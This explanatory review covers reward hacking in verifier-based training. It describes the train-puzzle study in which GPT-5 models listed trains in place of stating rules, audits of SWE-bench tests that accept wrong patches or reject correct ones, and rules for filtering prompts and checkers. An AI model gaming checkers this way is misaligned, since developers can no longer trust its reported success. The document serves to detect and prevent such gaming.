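Some prompts ask for a general rule but have a checker that tests only whether the rule fits the examples. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a rule that explains the difference. The checker applies the submitted rule to the same trains, so it can accept logically equivalent rules even when they look very different, but a model can also pass by listing the eastbound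 trains.

Renaming the trains and cars exposes the trick. Suppose train0 and train2 have red cars, called car0 and car2, and go east. Train1 has a blue car and train3 a green one, and both go west. The developer gives every train and car a new name, leaves the colours alone, and applies the same response to both versions:

| Response | Original task | Renamed task |
|---|---|---|
| Any train with a red car goes east | pass | pass |
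| train0 and train2 go east | pass | fail |
| Any train that has car0 or car2 goes east | pass | fail |
| Any train with a blue car goes east | fail | fail |

The third response is a list disguised as a rule. Helff and colleagues found both kinds of list in the output of GPT-5 models. They count a response as a shortcut if it passes the original task and fails the renamed one. The model never sees the renamed task, so the test needs no extra response or access to the model's reasoning. The new names should not already be in use, because the list would still pass if the developer only swapped the names of train0 and train2, which are both eastbound.

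Each model received 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows how many responses were shortcuts, and how many of the hard puzzles each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
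| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

GPT-5 nano solved almost none of the hard puzzles, but the original checker would have given it about 77%, the highest score in the group. GPT-5 would have received about 50%.

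Shortcuts became more common as the puzzles got harder, which is consistent with models using them when they can't find the rule. GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts when it had more time to think, but it also solved more puzzles without them. GPT-5 nano accounts for almost three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the totals are a poor guide to how the other models behave.

The table supports a weaker claim than Helff and colleagues' conclusion that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. No model without RLVR took a shortcut, but neither did GPT-5 mini at low effort or two of the OLMo models trained with RLVR. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT models, so their classification is an assumption. Three of the eight models without RLVR were Ministral models, and about half of their answers weren't valid logic programs, so those answers couldn't have passed as shortcuts.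 The comparison between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B is more informative because the newer version was trained with reinforcement learning for longer. It produced 13 shortcuts, while the older one produced none.

### Training with and without the renamed task

The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original checker and the other from the renamed task. The researchers recorded both scores for each copy, with a maximum of 10.

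With the original checker, the original score and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. A pilot run of 200 steps would not have revealed this problem. When the reward came from the renamed task instead, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

The experiment involved one model, one kind of puzzle and one run with each checker. But since only the checker differed between runs, it is good evidence that the weak checker caused the shortcuts. It also shows that restating a task can fix a flawed prompt as well as reveal the flaw, because the developer can require every response to pass both versions.

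The repair can also be exploited. Renaming changes only the names, so a policy could list the eastbound trains by description, such as "one with a red car and two wheels" and "one with a short green car and a closed roof". That list would pass both versions and leave no gap between the scores. To catch it, the checker would have to apply the response to new trains that follow the same rule. The small gap in the second run therefore shows that the model had stopped relying on names, but not that it always found the intended rule.

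### Which tasks can be restated

Restating is easiest when the checker can apply the response to a second case, as it can with a rule, a formula or a program. For the tank problem, the prompt could ask for a formula that gives the remaining water in terms of the starting volume V. A response that always returns 21,000 would then fail when the checker changes V, while 5V/8 would be correct for any V.

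A single number can't be reused this way, so the developer has to give the model the restated prompt and collect a new response. Replacing the tank with a grain silo but keeping the numbers tests whether the model depends on the wording, and changing the numbers tests whether it has memorized the answer. A tank that holds 48,000 litres and loses three eighths has 30,000 left, so a model that still outputs 21,000 has probably memorized it. Since responses vary, the developer should compare success rates over several attempts at each version.

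Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question will expose a policy that has learned to favour one letter. If the developer suspects that the prompt leaks its answer, the best thing to change is the leak. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one, a model that had been copying the hint gave the wrong answer.

The restated task must be as difficult as the original. If the tank held 33,617 litres, the answer would be 21,010.625, and a model might fail because the arithmetic is harder. The developer should also run a known correct solution through the new version, since a mistake in the restatement would make genuine solutions look like shortcuts.

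Some tasks can't be restated by changing the names in them, because the answer depends on those names. A question about the boiling point of sodium has a different answer if sodium becomes potassium, and no answer if it becomes "substance X". For such questions, the developer can still rephrase the question or withhold the source that the model is supposed to consult.

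## Testing the unit tests that grade code

When the answer to a prompt is a program, the checker runs it on chosen inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Each comparison is a unit test, and all the tests for one prompt form its suite. A developer can test a suite much as they would test an answer checker, using wrong programs as distractors and correct programs written in different ways as paraphrases.

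Suppose the prompt asks for a function `remaining(start, losses)` that returns how many litres are left in a tank after a list of losses. Losses are never negative, and a tank that runs dry stays at zero. The suite has two tests, and the developer adds a third:

| Program | Start 33,600, lose 12,600 (expect 21,000) | Start 500, lose 200 and 100 (expect 200) | Added test: start 100, lose 80 and 50 (expect 0) |
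|---|---|---|---|
| A: subtracts the total loss | pass | pass | fail (returns −30) |
| B: subtracts the total loss and turns a negative result into 0 | pass | pass | pass |
| C: subtracts the losses one by one and turns each negative result into 0 | pass | pass | pass |

Program A is wrong, but the original suite accepts it because neither test empties the tank. The added test separates it from the two correct programs.

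An extra test can also reject correct programs. Suppose the developer tries a tank of 100 litres with losses of 150 and −20, an input that the prompt rules out. Program B returns 0, while program C empties the tank, adds 20 litres back and returns 20. Both programs are correct, but the test will reject at least one of them, whatever the expected output. The developer therefore has to run every new test on the correct programs as well as the wrong ones.

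### Writing tests that wrong programs fail

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) produced tests of this kind for 26,600 programming contest problems. Many wrong answers to such problems are programs that give the right output but take too long. For example, a simple method for adding up distances in a tree (a branching network) is fast on random trees, which are shallow, but very slow on a tree that is a single long chain. Random test inputs will probably never include such a chain.

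The researchers had GPT-4o describe several flawed programs, work out which inputs would make each one fail, and write code to generate those inputs. Other inputs came directly from GPT-4o or from random generators. To get the expected outputs, they ran up to eight human-written solutions and required two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The whole process cost about $0.23 per problem.

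They then submitted programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to the contest sites, or ran them on official tests, to learn which were correct. The table compares their tests with those in two existing collections, TACO and CodeContests, with results averaged over four difficulty levels.

| Tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% |
| New tests: inputs written directly by GPT-4o | 42.4% | 92.3% |
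| The same, plus randomly generated inputs | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| The same, plus inputs aimed at flawed programs | 79.2% | 91.7% |

Aiming the tests at flawed programs raised precision by 14.5 points and barely lowered recall. But on the hardest problems, precision was still only 55.9%, compared with 17.8% for TACO, so nearly half of the programs the new tests accepted were wrong. The same tests have lower precision when a model solves fewer problems, because more of the programs being tested are wrong. On programs written by people rather than models, the new tests had slightly lower precision than TACO (79.1% against 81.5%) but much higher recall.

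### Wrong patches that real projects' tests accept

Tests from ordinary software projects are harder to judge than tests for contest problems, which come with precise specifications and many known solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch, a set of changes to that code. The grader runs the tests that came with the project's own fix, along with older tests that should still pass.

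Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches meant to pass these tests, then ran each patch with the project's own test program in an isolated Docker copy of the software environment. One task was dropped because its reference patch was unusable. The tests accepted an incorrect patch on 14 of the remaining 49 tasks (29%). The model succeeded on its first attempt in nine of those tasks, and in later rounds in the other five, when it could see why its earlier patches had failed.

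Rajan also tested 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training, with one incorrect patch each. Three patches could not be applied, and one task had a technical error. In 4 of the remaining 16 tasks (25%), the tests accepted the incorrect patch, compared with 9 of 49 (18%) for a first attempt on SWE-bench Verified.

Both samples are small. Even if Rajan had drawn them at random, the true rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. Rajan also acknowledges that the whole SWE-bench sample comes from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, Django and Astropy, so the result is weak evidence about the other ten.

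Rajan treats the rates as minimums, since a stronger attacker or more attempts might break more suites. The rates could also be too high, because the audit uses a Docker run to prove that the tests accept a patch but has no similar run to prove that the patch is wrong. It relies on Claude having written an incorrect patch when asked to.

A weak test suite matters more if models benefit from it. Rajan compared the pass rates of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified on the 14 flagged tasks and the other 35. Pass rates were 25.64 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks, and still 14.14 points higher among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult. Of the 134 submissions, 123 had a higher pass rate on the flagged tasks.

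This fits the idea that models get credit for wrong patches but doesn't prove it, because the comparison doesn't show whether the passing patches were wrong. All the submissions also faced the same 49 tasks, so if the 14 flagged tasks happened to be easier than their ratings suggest, nearly every submission would show the same gap. The reported 95% interval, from 11.80 to 16.48 points, pools the results as if they were 134 separate studies, so it understates the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

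### Why most of the generated tests were faulty

Rajan next tried to repair 11 tasks that a combined quality score had marked as worth fixing. A language model wrote new tests to block the incorrect patches, and a second model read each test and judged whether it would work. The second model judged that the new tests repaired 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then checked 8 of the judge's 24 approvals by running the tests. Only one test passed on the correct patch and failed on the incorrect one. Six failed on the correct patch, and the test program couldn't load the eighth.

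The six failures were ordinary programming mistakes. One test referred to a class by the wrong name for that file. Another assumed that Django's `escape()` function turns HTML codes into characters, when it does the opposite. A third supplied the same argument twice, which causes an error in any correct version of the program. The judge correctly identified what each test was supposed to check but did not detect that correct code would fail it.

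Rajan therefore added a run on the correct patch before the judge's review:

1. The model writes a test to block an incorrect patch.
2. The program runs the test on the correct patch and discards it if it fails.
3. The judge reads each surviving test and decides whether it would catch the incorrect patch.
4. If any incorrect patch remains unblocked, the model tries again, for up to three rounds in all.

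With this loop, the model wrote 111 tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. In training, a policy could have submitted the project's own fix and received no reward. Discarding the faulty tests without replacing them would have repaired only 3 of the 11 tasks. Retries raised that to 9, at a cost of $3.60. A retry prompt that simply asked for more tests worked as well as one that asked for different kinds.

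The figure of 9 still depends on the judge, because the loop never runs a new test on the incorrect patch it is meant to reject. A developer can easily add that run and then doesn't need the judge for this decision. Passing the reference patch shows only that the new test accepts one correct solution.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A test based on the reference patch may check for something that only that patch does. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that uses plausible wrong patches to strengthen SWE-bench tests while still accepting correct alternatives. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. The final suites rejected 2,184 (about a fifth) of the 11,041 patches that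 had passed the original suites.

People write flawed tests too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One problem is to make a diagram tool show Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails before the tests start.

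In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. For example, one project fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests cover all three although the problem describes only one. The remaining seven problems had other flaws. According to OpenAI's summary, the tests in at least 59.4% of the audited problems reject correct solutions, but in the detailed account that figure also includes problems with flawed descriptions.

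In training, a test that requires an unstated name rewards a policy for guessing or remembering it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. On one Django task, the tests depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

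The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and these are especially likely to have tests that reject correct solutions. If none of the other 362 problems had such flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 of 500, or 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, but this audit can't show by how much.

Rajan cites the 59.4% figure as further evidence that many coding tasks don't measure what they should, but the two audits mostly found opposite errors. Adding tests can fix a suite that accepts wrong patches, but one that rejects correct patches needs a looser test or a more complete prompt instead.

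OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew this advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken.

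This estimate combines both kinds of error, counting strict tests, missing requirements and misleading prompts as well as lenient tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose lenient tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. The filter may have missed some lenient suites because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal strict tests than lenient ones.

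The audits used different samples and counted different faults:

| Audit | Tasks examined | Fault counted | Tasks with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | 49, from two projects | accepts an incorrect patch | 14 (29%) |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym | 16 usable, from a random 20 | accepts an incorrect patch | 4 (25%) |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | mostly, rejects correct patches | 82 (59.4%) |
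| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731, of which 286 had a close review | either error, or a faulty prompt | about 30% |

To find tests that are too strict, a developer can ask several people or models to solve the task from the prompt, without seeing the reference solution or the tests. If a solution looks correct but fails a test, someone has to read that test and decide whether the prompt requires what the test checks.

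### Training on leaky tests

These audits measured the tests but not their effect on a model in training, which Zhang studied in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, a later project that generated roughly 105 extra tests for each exercise. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps. One copy was rewarded using the original tests and the other using only the extra tests. The experiment used five random seeds, and Zhang used the extra tests to grade both copies on 292 new exercises.

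The copy trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other copy, but scored 0.20 points lower on the new exercises (90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower). So the weak tests made training look more successful than it was, but did little measurable harm to the model.

However, neither copy improved much. Their scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises and by less than 2 points on a second benchmark. A loss of 0.74 points would be small overall but a sizeable share of the model's gain from training.

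Mistakes in the extra tests also caused part of the difference in reward. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that only 47.57% were definitely wrong. In one exercise, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. MBPP+ took the expected outputs from a reference solution with a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have the wrong expected output, such as 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa". Comparing the outputs of two independent solutions, as He and colleagues did, might have caught this mistake.

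### Why leaky tests did not cause a collapse

The arithmetic checker that rewarded the word "python" caused a collapse. The MBPP tests also accept wrong answers, but a policy can't exploit them nearly as easily.

The errors in the MBPP tests were reachable, since untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. But a policy could not reuse them from one exercise to the next. A missing test for an empty tank, for example, helps a policy only on problems where the tank can run dry. The errors also saved little work, because a program with a subtle bug takes about as much effort to write as a correct one.

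The training record supports this explanation. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, both at the start of training and at the end. In the largest persistent leak that Zhang examined, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy had not converged on one rewarded mistake. When a group contained both a correct program and a wrong one that passed, training reinforced them equally.

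In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, however, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only those programs. This share did not grow during training. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although for one of them the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results in much the same way, by separating errors that a policy can learn to trigger from errors it can't. A code checker can have either kind. If it accepts any program that prints the expected output, as Ray's toy checker did, the same trick may work on every task. Zhang's result covers short exercises and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang notes that other researchers found more reward hacking on longer tasks.

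Better tests may also matter more on harder problems. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 contest problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, then tried the original model and both trained versions on 105 new problems. With one attempt per problem, the original model solved 38.5% on average, the version trained with TACO's tests 37.0%, and the version trained with the new tests 39.4%. With ten attempts, the version trained with TACO's tests solved 57.1% and the one trained with the new tests 64.8%, a difference of eight problems. The experiment is small, but its results fit with TACO's low precision on difficult problems.

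### Finding the leaks with 16 samples

Zhang also tested whether a developer could predict before training which exercises would reward wrong programs. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang ran both test suites on them. An exercise's leak score is the fraction of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra tests. If 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra tests, the score is 0.4.

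These scores were a good predictor of the share of programs rewarded in training that later failed the extra tests. Across 216 exercises, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.81 and 0.70 for the two other models. On the 77 exercises that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

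The score predicts where a policy will receive undeserved reward, but not how much harm that will do. On new exercises flagged by the same audit, the Qwen model trained with the original tests did 1.6 points worse than its counterpart. Another model did about 1.4 points better when trained with the original tests.

A score of zero can also be misleading. If the untrained model rarely solves an exercise, only one or two of its 16 programs may pass the original tests, which is too few to reveal a leak. When Zhang repeated the audit with programs written during training, it flagged 74 exercises that the first audit had not. A developer should therefore record how many programs passed, and collect more samples when very few did.

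The audit also needs a second, stricter test suite, which many datasets don't have. A language model could read the accepted programs instead, but its accuracy may depend on which model wrote them. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared correct programs with wrong ones that had passed the tests, it ranked the correct one higher about 89% of the time if a small model had written them, and about 62% of the time if it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%. This suggests that a judge's accuracy on a weak model's mistakes is a poor guide to how well it will find a strong model's. It doesn't prove that models are worse at judging their own code, because the two sets of programs differed.

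Where a stricter suite exists, the audit can greatly reduce repair work, because a few exercises account for many of the apparent false positives. Zhang estimates that fixing the 18 worst of the 250 training suites would remove about half of them. Some of those 18 rank high only because the extra tests reject correct programs, so the developer has to check both suites before deciding which one to repair.

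## Setting thresholds and deciding which prompts to keep

After the tests, the developer has several numbers for each prompt and must decide whether to train on it. Researchers call at least three of these numbers the "pass rate", and a good value for one may be bad for another.

### Three pass rates

| Rate | Responses given to the checker | Desired value |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase acceptance | correct answers in other forms | 100% of the forms in the contract |
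| Distractor acceptance | responses known to be wrong | 0% |
| Policy pass rate | the model's own responses, right or wrong | above 0% and below 100% |

Paraphrase and distractor acceptance describe the checker. Developers usually read the policy pass rate as a measure of difficulty, but it depends on the checker too:

policy pass rate = p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

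Here p is the share of the model's responses that are correct. Three very different prompts can have the same policy pass rate:

| Prompt | Responses that are correct | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Policy pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly hard, sound checker | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Very hard, lenient checker | 4% | 27% | 0% | 30% |
| Easy, strict checker | 90% | 0% | 67% | 30% |

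A pass rate near 100% is also ambiguous, because the prompt may be easy or the policy may have found a trick, as GPT-5 nano did on the hard train puzzles. Rajan considered using models' pass rates to control for difficulty when comparing hackable tasks with sound ones, but rejected the idea because gaming inflates those rates.

A pass rate near zero can also mislead, because the tests may be rejecting correct answers. *CodeContests+* (2025), which rebuilds the tests for a large collection of programming contest problems, ran the original tests on real submissions, up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones per problem. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the incorrect submissions but also at least 90% of the correct ones. Many tests had invalid inputs, and others accepted only one output where several were correct. Distractor acceptance looks excellent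 on these problems, and a developer who checked only the policy pass rate would probably classify them as very hard.

### Cut-offs for difficulty

Most published cut-offs apply to the policy pass rate, because a group in which every response has the same reward teaches the policy nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such a group "silent". If the policy pass rate is r and the group has G responses, the chance of a silent group is

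r^G + (1 − r)^G

The chance that all 16 responses to a prompt get the same reward is 44% at a pass rate of 5%, almost zero at 50%, and 19% at 90%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that a pass rate of 50% also gives the most pairs of one rewarded and one unrewarded response. A group of 16 with eight successes contains 64 such pairs, while a group with one success contains 15.

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system that discards groups whose attempts all receive the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The system reached the same performance faster this way. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that because this method gives every prompt the same number of attempts, hard prompts mostly drop out and training favours moderately difficult ones. Its own method gives hard prompts more attempts.

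Other developers measure difficulty before training. *Kimi k1.5* sampled ten answers per prompt and used the pass rate to filter out most trivial cases, but gives no exact cutoff. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) keeps mathematics problems that the starting model solves in one to four of eight attempts. The training reward rose significantly with this filter and barely rose without it. This comparison covers only reward during training, so it doesn't by itself show better accuracy on new problems.

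The limits vary between projects. *VeriGraph* (2026), about agents that analyse data, keeps prompts with pass rates from 10% to 80%, which means one to six successes in eight attempts. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) uses 20% to 90% over ten attempts by a 32-billion-parameter model. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) removes problems that its model solves in all eight attempts but keeps some of those it never solves. Muennighoff and colleagues drop problems that weak models always solve or strong models never solve.

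*QUBRIC* (2026), which uses lists of criteria to reward answers to open-ended questions, tested how much the limits matter by comparing three bands. It chose 20% to 50%, partly because that band gave about 8,000 examples, enough for its training budget. The 40% to 60% band gave 7,600 examples, and the 10% to 30% band gave only 3,500. The chosen band scored 0.9 to 4.4 points higher than the others on two measures and up to 1.6 points lower on a third. These differences are small, and the amount of data may explain some of them.

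Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of a prompt's pass rate. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate falls outside the *INTELLECT-2* limits 37% of the time, and if the true rate is 70%, it falls inside them 19% of the time.

These bands can also select for faulty checkers, which is a more serious problem. If the policy never solves a prompt, the pass rate should be zero and the filter should remove the prompt. But if the checker accepts 15% of the wrong answers, the pass rate is 15% and the prompt stays in *VeriGraph*'s band. Likewise, if the policy always solves a prompt but the checker rejects half of the answers over a stray full stop, the pass rate is 50% and the prompt looks ideal. *Kimi k1.5* also describes sampling each problem in proportion to 1 minus its success rate, which gives the greatest weight to any prompt whose checker rejects everything.

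*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that stalled training usually had one of three causes: prompts that were too easy, prompts that were practically impossible, or faults in the checker or data that made a shortcut easier than reasoning. A pass-rate band filters out the easy and impossible prompts, but it doesn't prevent shortcuts. The developer should therefore test and repair the checker before measuring difficulty.

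### Cut-offs for the checker

There seems to be no common standard for how many wrong answers a checker may accept. The clearest published limit comes from *CodeContests+*, which marks a problem as high-quality if its tests accept at least 90% of the correct programs and reject at least 90% of the incorrect ones. The dataset includes both rates for every problem so that users can set their own limits.

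Requiring test suites to reject every wrong program would exclude many existing suites. *CodeContests-O* (2026) ran several versions of the tests on about 11 million programs. The original tests accepted 18.5% of the wrong programs on average. The smallest *CodeContests+* suites accepted 14.0%, and suites about four times as large accepted 10.7%. The larger suites also accepted slightly fewer correct programs, 83.8% compared with 85.7%.

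*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sets a much looser threshold for checkers written by a language model. Its system, AutoIF, starts with instructions that a program can check, such as keeping a response under 20 characters. A language model writes several checking functions and several test cases for each instruction. AutoIF keeps a function only if it gives the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions give the expected verdict on it. The model then translates each surviving function back into an instruction, and AutoIF discards the original instruction if the new one contradicts it.

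A function can pass the first part of this test while getting almost half of the cases wrong. The limit applies to overall accuracy, which combines false positives and false negatives. Since the same model writes both the functions and the cases, they will agree if both contain the same misunderstanding. The translation step may catch some of these errors.

Rajan combines several measurements into one score for each coding task:

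score = 0.35 V + 0.30 (1 − H) + 0.20 F1 + 0.15 D

V measures how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, and H is the share of deliberately incorrect patches that pass. F1 compares the verdicts of a language model judge with the results of running the code. D uses the pass rates of public submissions to estimate how much a model could learn from the task. Tasks scoring above 0.70 are kept, those between 0.40 and 0.70 are sent for repair, and those below 0.40 are dropped. Rajan did not tune the weights on validation data and calls the three-way split a policy choice.

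An average like this can hide a false positive, the fault that matters most. If one of three incorrect patches passes and every other part of the score is perfect, the score is 0.90 and the developer keeps the task. In Rajan's audit, the tests accepted an incorrect patch on 14 tasks, but only 12 tasks scored 0.70 or less, so at least two tasks with a proven false positive were marked for keeping. D also relies on pass rates, and Rajan points out elsewhere in the paper that gaming can inflate them. A developer who uses the score should treat a proven false positive as a separate reason to inspect the task.

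The table lists the published limits together with what they measure.

| Source | Measurement | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* | correct guesses in eight tries without reasoning | remove if there is at least one |
| *Kimi k1.5* | policy pass rate over ten answers | removes most trivial prompts; no exact limit published |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | correct guesses by small models in eight tries | remove if there is at least one |
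| Muennighoff and colleagues | pass rates of weak and strong models | remove if weak models always succeed or strong ones never do |
| *DAPO* | pass rate within a training group | discard the group at 0% or 100% |
| *INTELLECT-2* | policy pass rate over eight answers | keep 12.5% to 50% |
| *VeriGraph* | policy pass rate over eight answers | keep 10% to 80% |
| *Falcon-H1R* | policy pass rate over eight answers | remove 100%; keep some at 0% |
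| *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* | another model's pass rate over ten answers | keep 20% to 90% |
| *QUBRIC* | policy pass rate before training | keep 20% to 50% |
| Dong and colleagues | accuracy of generated checking functions and test cases | keep each if above 50% |
| *CodeContests+* | correct programs accepted and wrong programs rejected | both at least 90% |
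| Rajan | combined quality score | keep above 0.70; repair from 0.40 to 0.70; drop below 0.40 |

### How many distractors are enough

Even if a checker accepts no distractors, its true acceptance rate may be above zero. Suppose it rejects all n distractors in a random sample. The highest acceptance rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − rate)^n = 0.05

The answer is roughly 3 divided by n.

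| Distractors tested, none accepted | Upper limit on the acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

These limits assume that the distractors are independent and drawn at random from the wrong answers the developer cares about. Three hundred off-by-one answers to problems whose reference answers are small numbers are close to a single test, because a rule-based checker will treat them alike. A random sample of the policy's own mistakes comes closer to meeting the assumption, but the result applies only to that policy at that point in training.

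Whether a 1% or 5% limit is good enough depends on how often the policy solves the prompt. The share of rewards that go to wrong answers is

(1 − p) × false-positive rate / policy pass rate

where p is again the share of responses that are correct. Take a checker that accepts 2% of wrong responses and rejects 7% of correct ones:

| Responses that are correct | Policy pass rate | Share of rewards that are false |
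|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 68% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 29% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2% |
| 90% | 83.9% | 0.2% |

The same checker is therefore nearly harmless on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, but if the policy solves a prompt only one time in twenty, more than a quarter of the checker's rewards go to wrong answers. Hard prompts need stricter checkers, which is an argument against using a single cut-off for a whole dataset.

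Suppose the developer wants at most 5% of rewards to be false. If half of the policy's attempts are correct, the checker can accept up to 4.9% of wrong responses, and rejecting all of 60 distractors is enough to show that it meets this limit. If 5% of the attempts are correct, the limit falls to 0.26%, and the checker would need to reject all of about 1,160 distractors.

For hard prompts, reading rewarded responses is more efficient. In the 5% row, collecting 20 of them would take about 300 attempts. If 29% of rewards are false, the chance that all 20 are correct is about one in a thousand. Someone still has to judge whether each response is right, but 20 responses are much less work than 1,160 distractors.

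All these figures stop applying once the policy learns to trigger a false positive more often.

### The tank prompt, worked to a decision

Suppose the developer sets four requirements for the tank prompt before running any tests. The checker must accept every paraphrase in the contract and reject every distractor. A model must not guess the answer in eight tries. Finally, the checker must reward at least one of 16 policy responses, but not all of them. The results (invented for illustration) are:

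| Test | Result | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases accepted | 18 of 20 | no |
| Distractors accepted | 3 of 60 | no |
| Correct guesses | 0 of 8 | yes |
| Policy responses rewarded | 4 of 16 | yes |

The checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 95% of the wrong ones. It would meet the *CodeContests+* limits, so a developer using those limits would keep the prompt unchanged.

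The individual failures lead to a different decision. The two rejected paraphrases, "21000." and "21,000 ." (with a space before the full stop), fail because the checker doesn't remove a closing full stop, so one new rule fixes both.

The three accepted distractors could have several explanations, all with the same acceptance rate of 5%:

| Accepted distractors | Fault | Value to the policy | Decision |
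|---|---|---|---|
| 20,999; 21,001; 21,002 | tolerance of one part in ten thousand | very little, since it must nearly solve the problem | require an exact whole number |
| three lists of candidate answers that include 21,000 | search for the reference anywhere in the response | reward without choosing an answer, on many prompts | withhold every prompt that uses this checker until the repair is done |
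| no text; an empty box; "Final answer:" with nothing after it | a missing answer counts as a pass | reward for no work, on every prompt | withhold every prompt that uses this checker until the repair is done |

The rate can't distinguish these cases because it depends on the mix of distractors the developer chose. Adding 60 more ordinary wrong numbers would halve it to 2.5% without making the checker safer. The risk depends on whether the policy can produce the accepted response, reuse it on other prompts and save work by doing so. A single accepted list is therefore a better reason to stop than three accepted near misses.

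Suppose the accepted distractors were lists. The developer reads the 16 policy responses and finds four correct solutions and one list. The checker rewarded the list and three of the solutions, but rejected the fourth because it ended in a full stop. In a GRPO update, the list would get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected solution would get −0.58.

The developer changes the checker to remove a closing full stop and to require one marked final answer containing a single number. It now accepts all 20 paraphrases, rejects all 60 distractors and rewards the four correct solutions. The policy pass rate is 4 of 16, or 25%, both before and after the repair. This is within every band in the table of cut-offs, even though a quarter of the original rewards were false.

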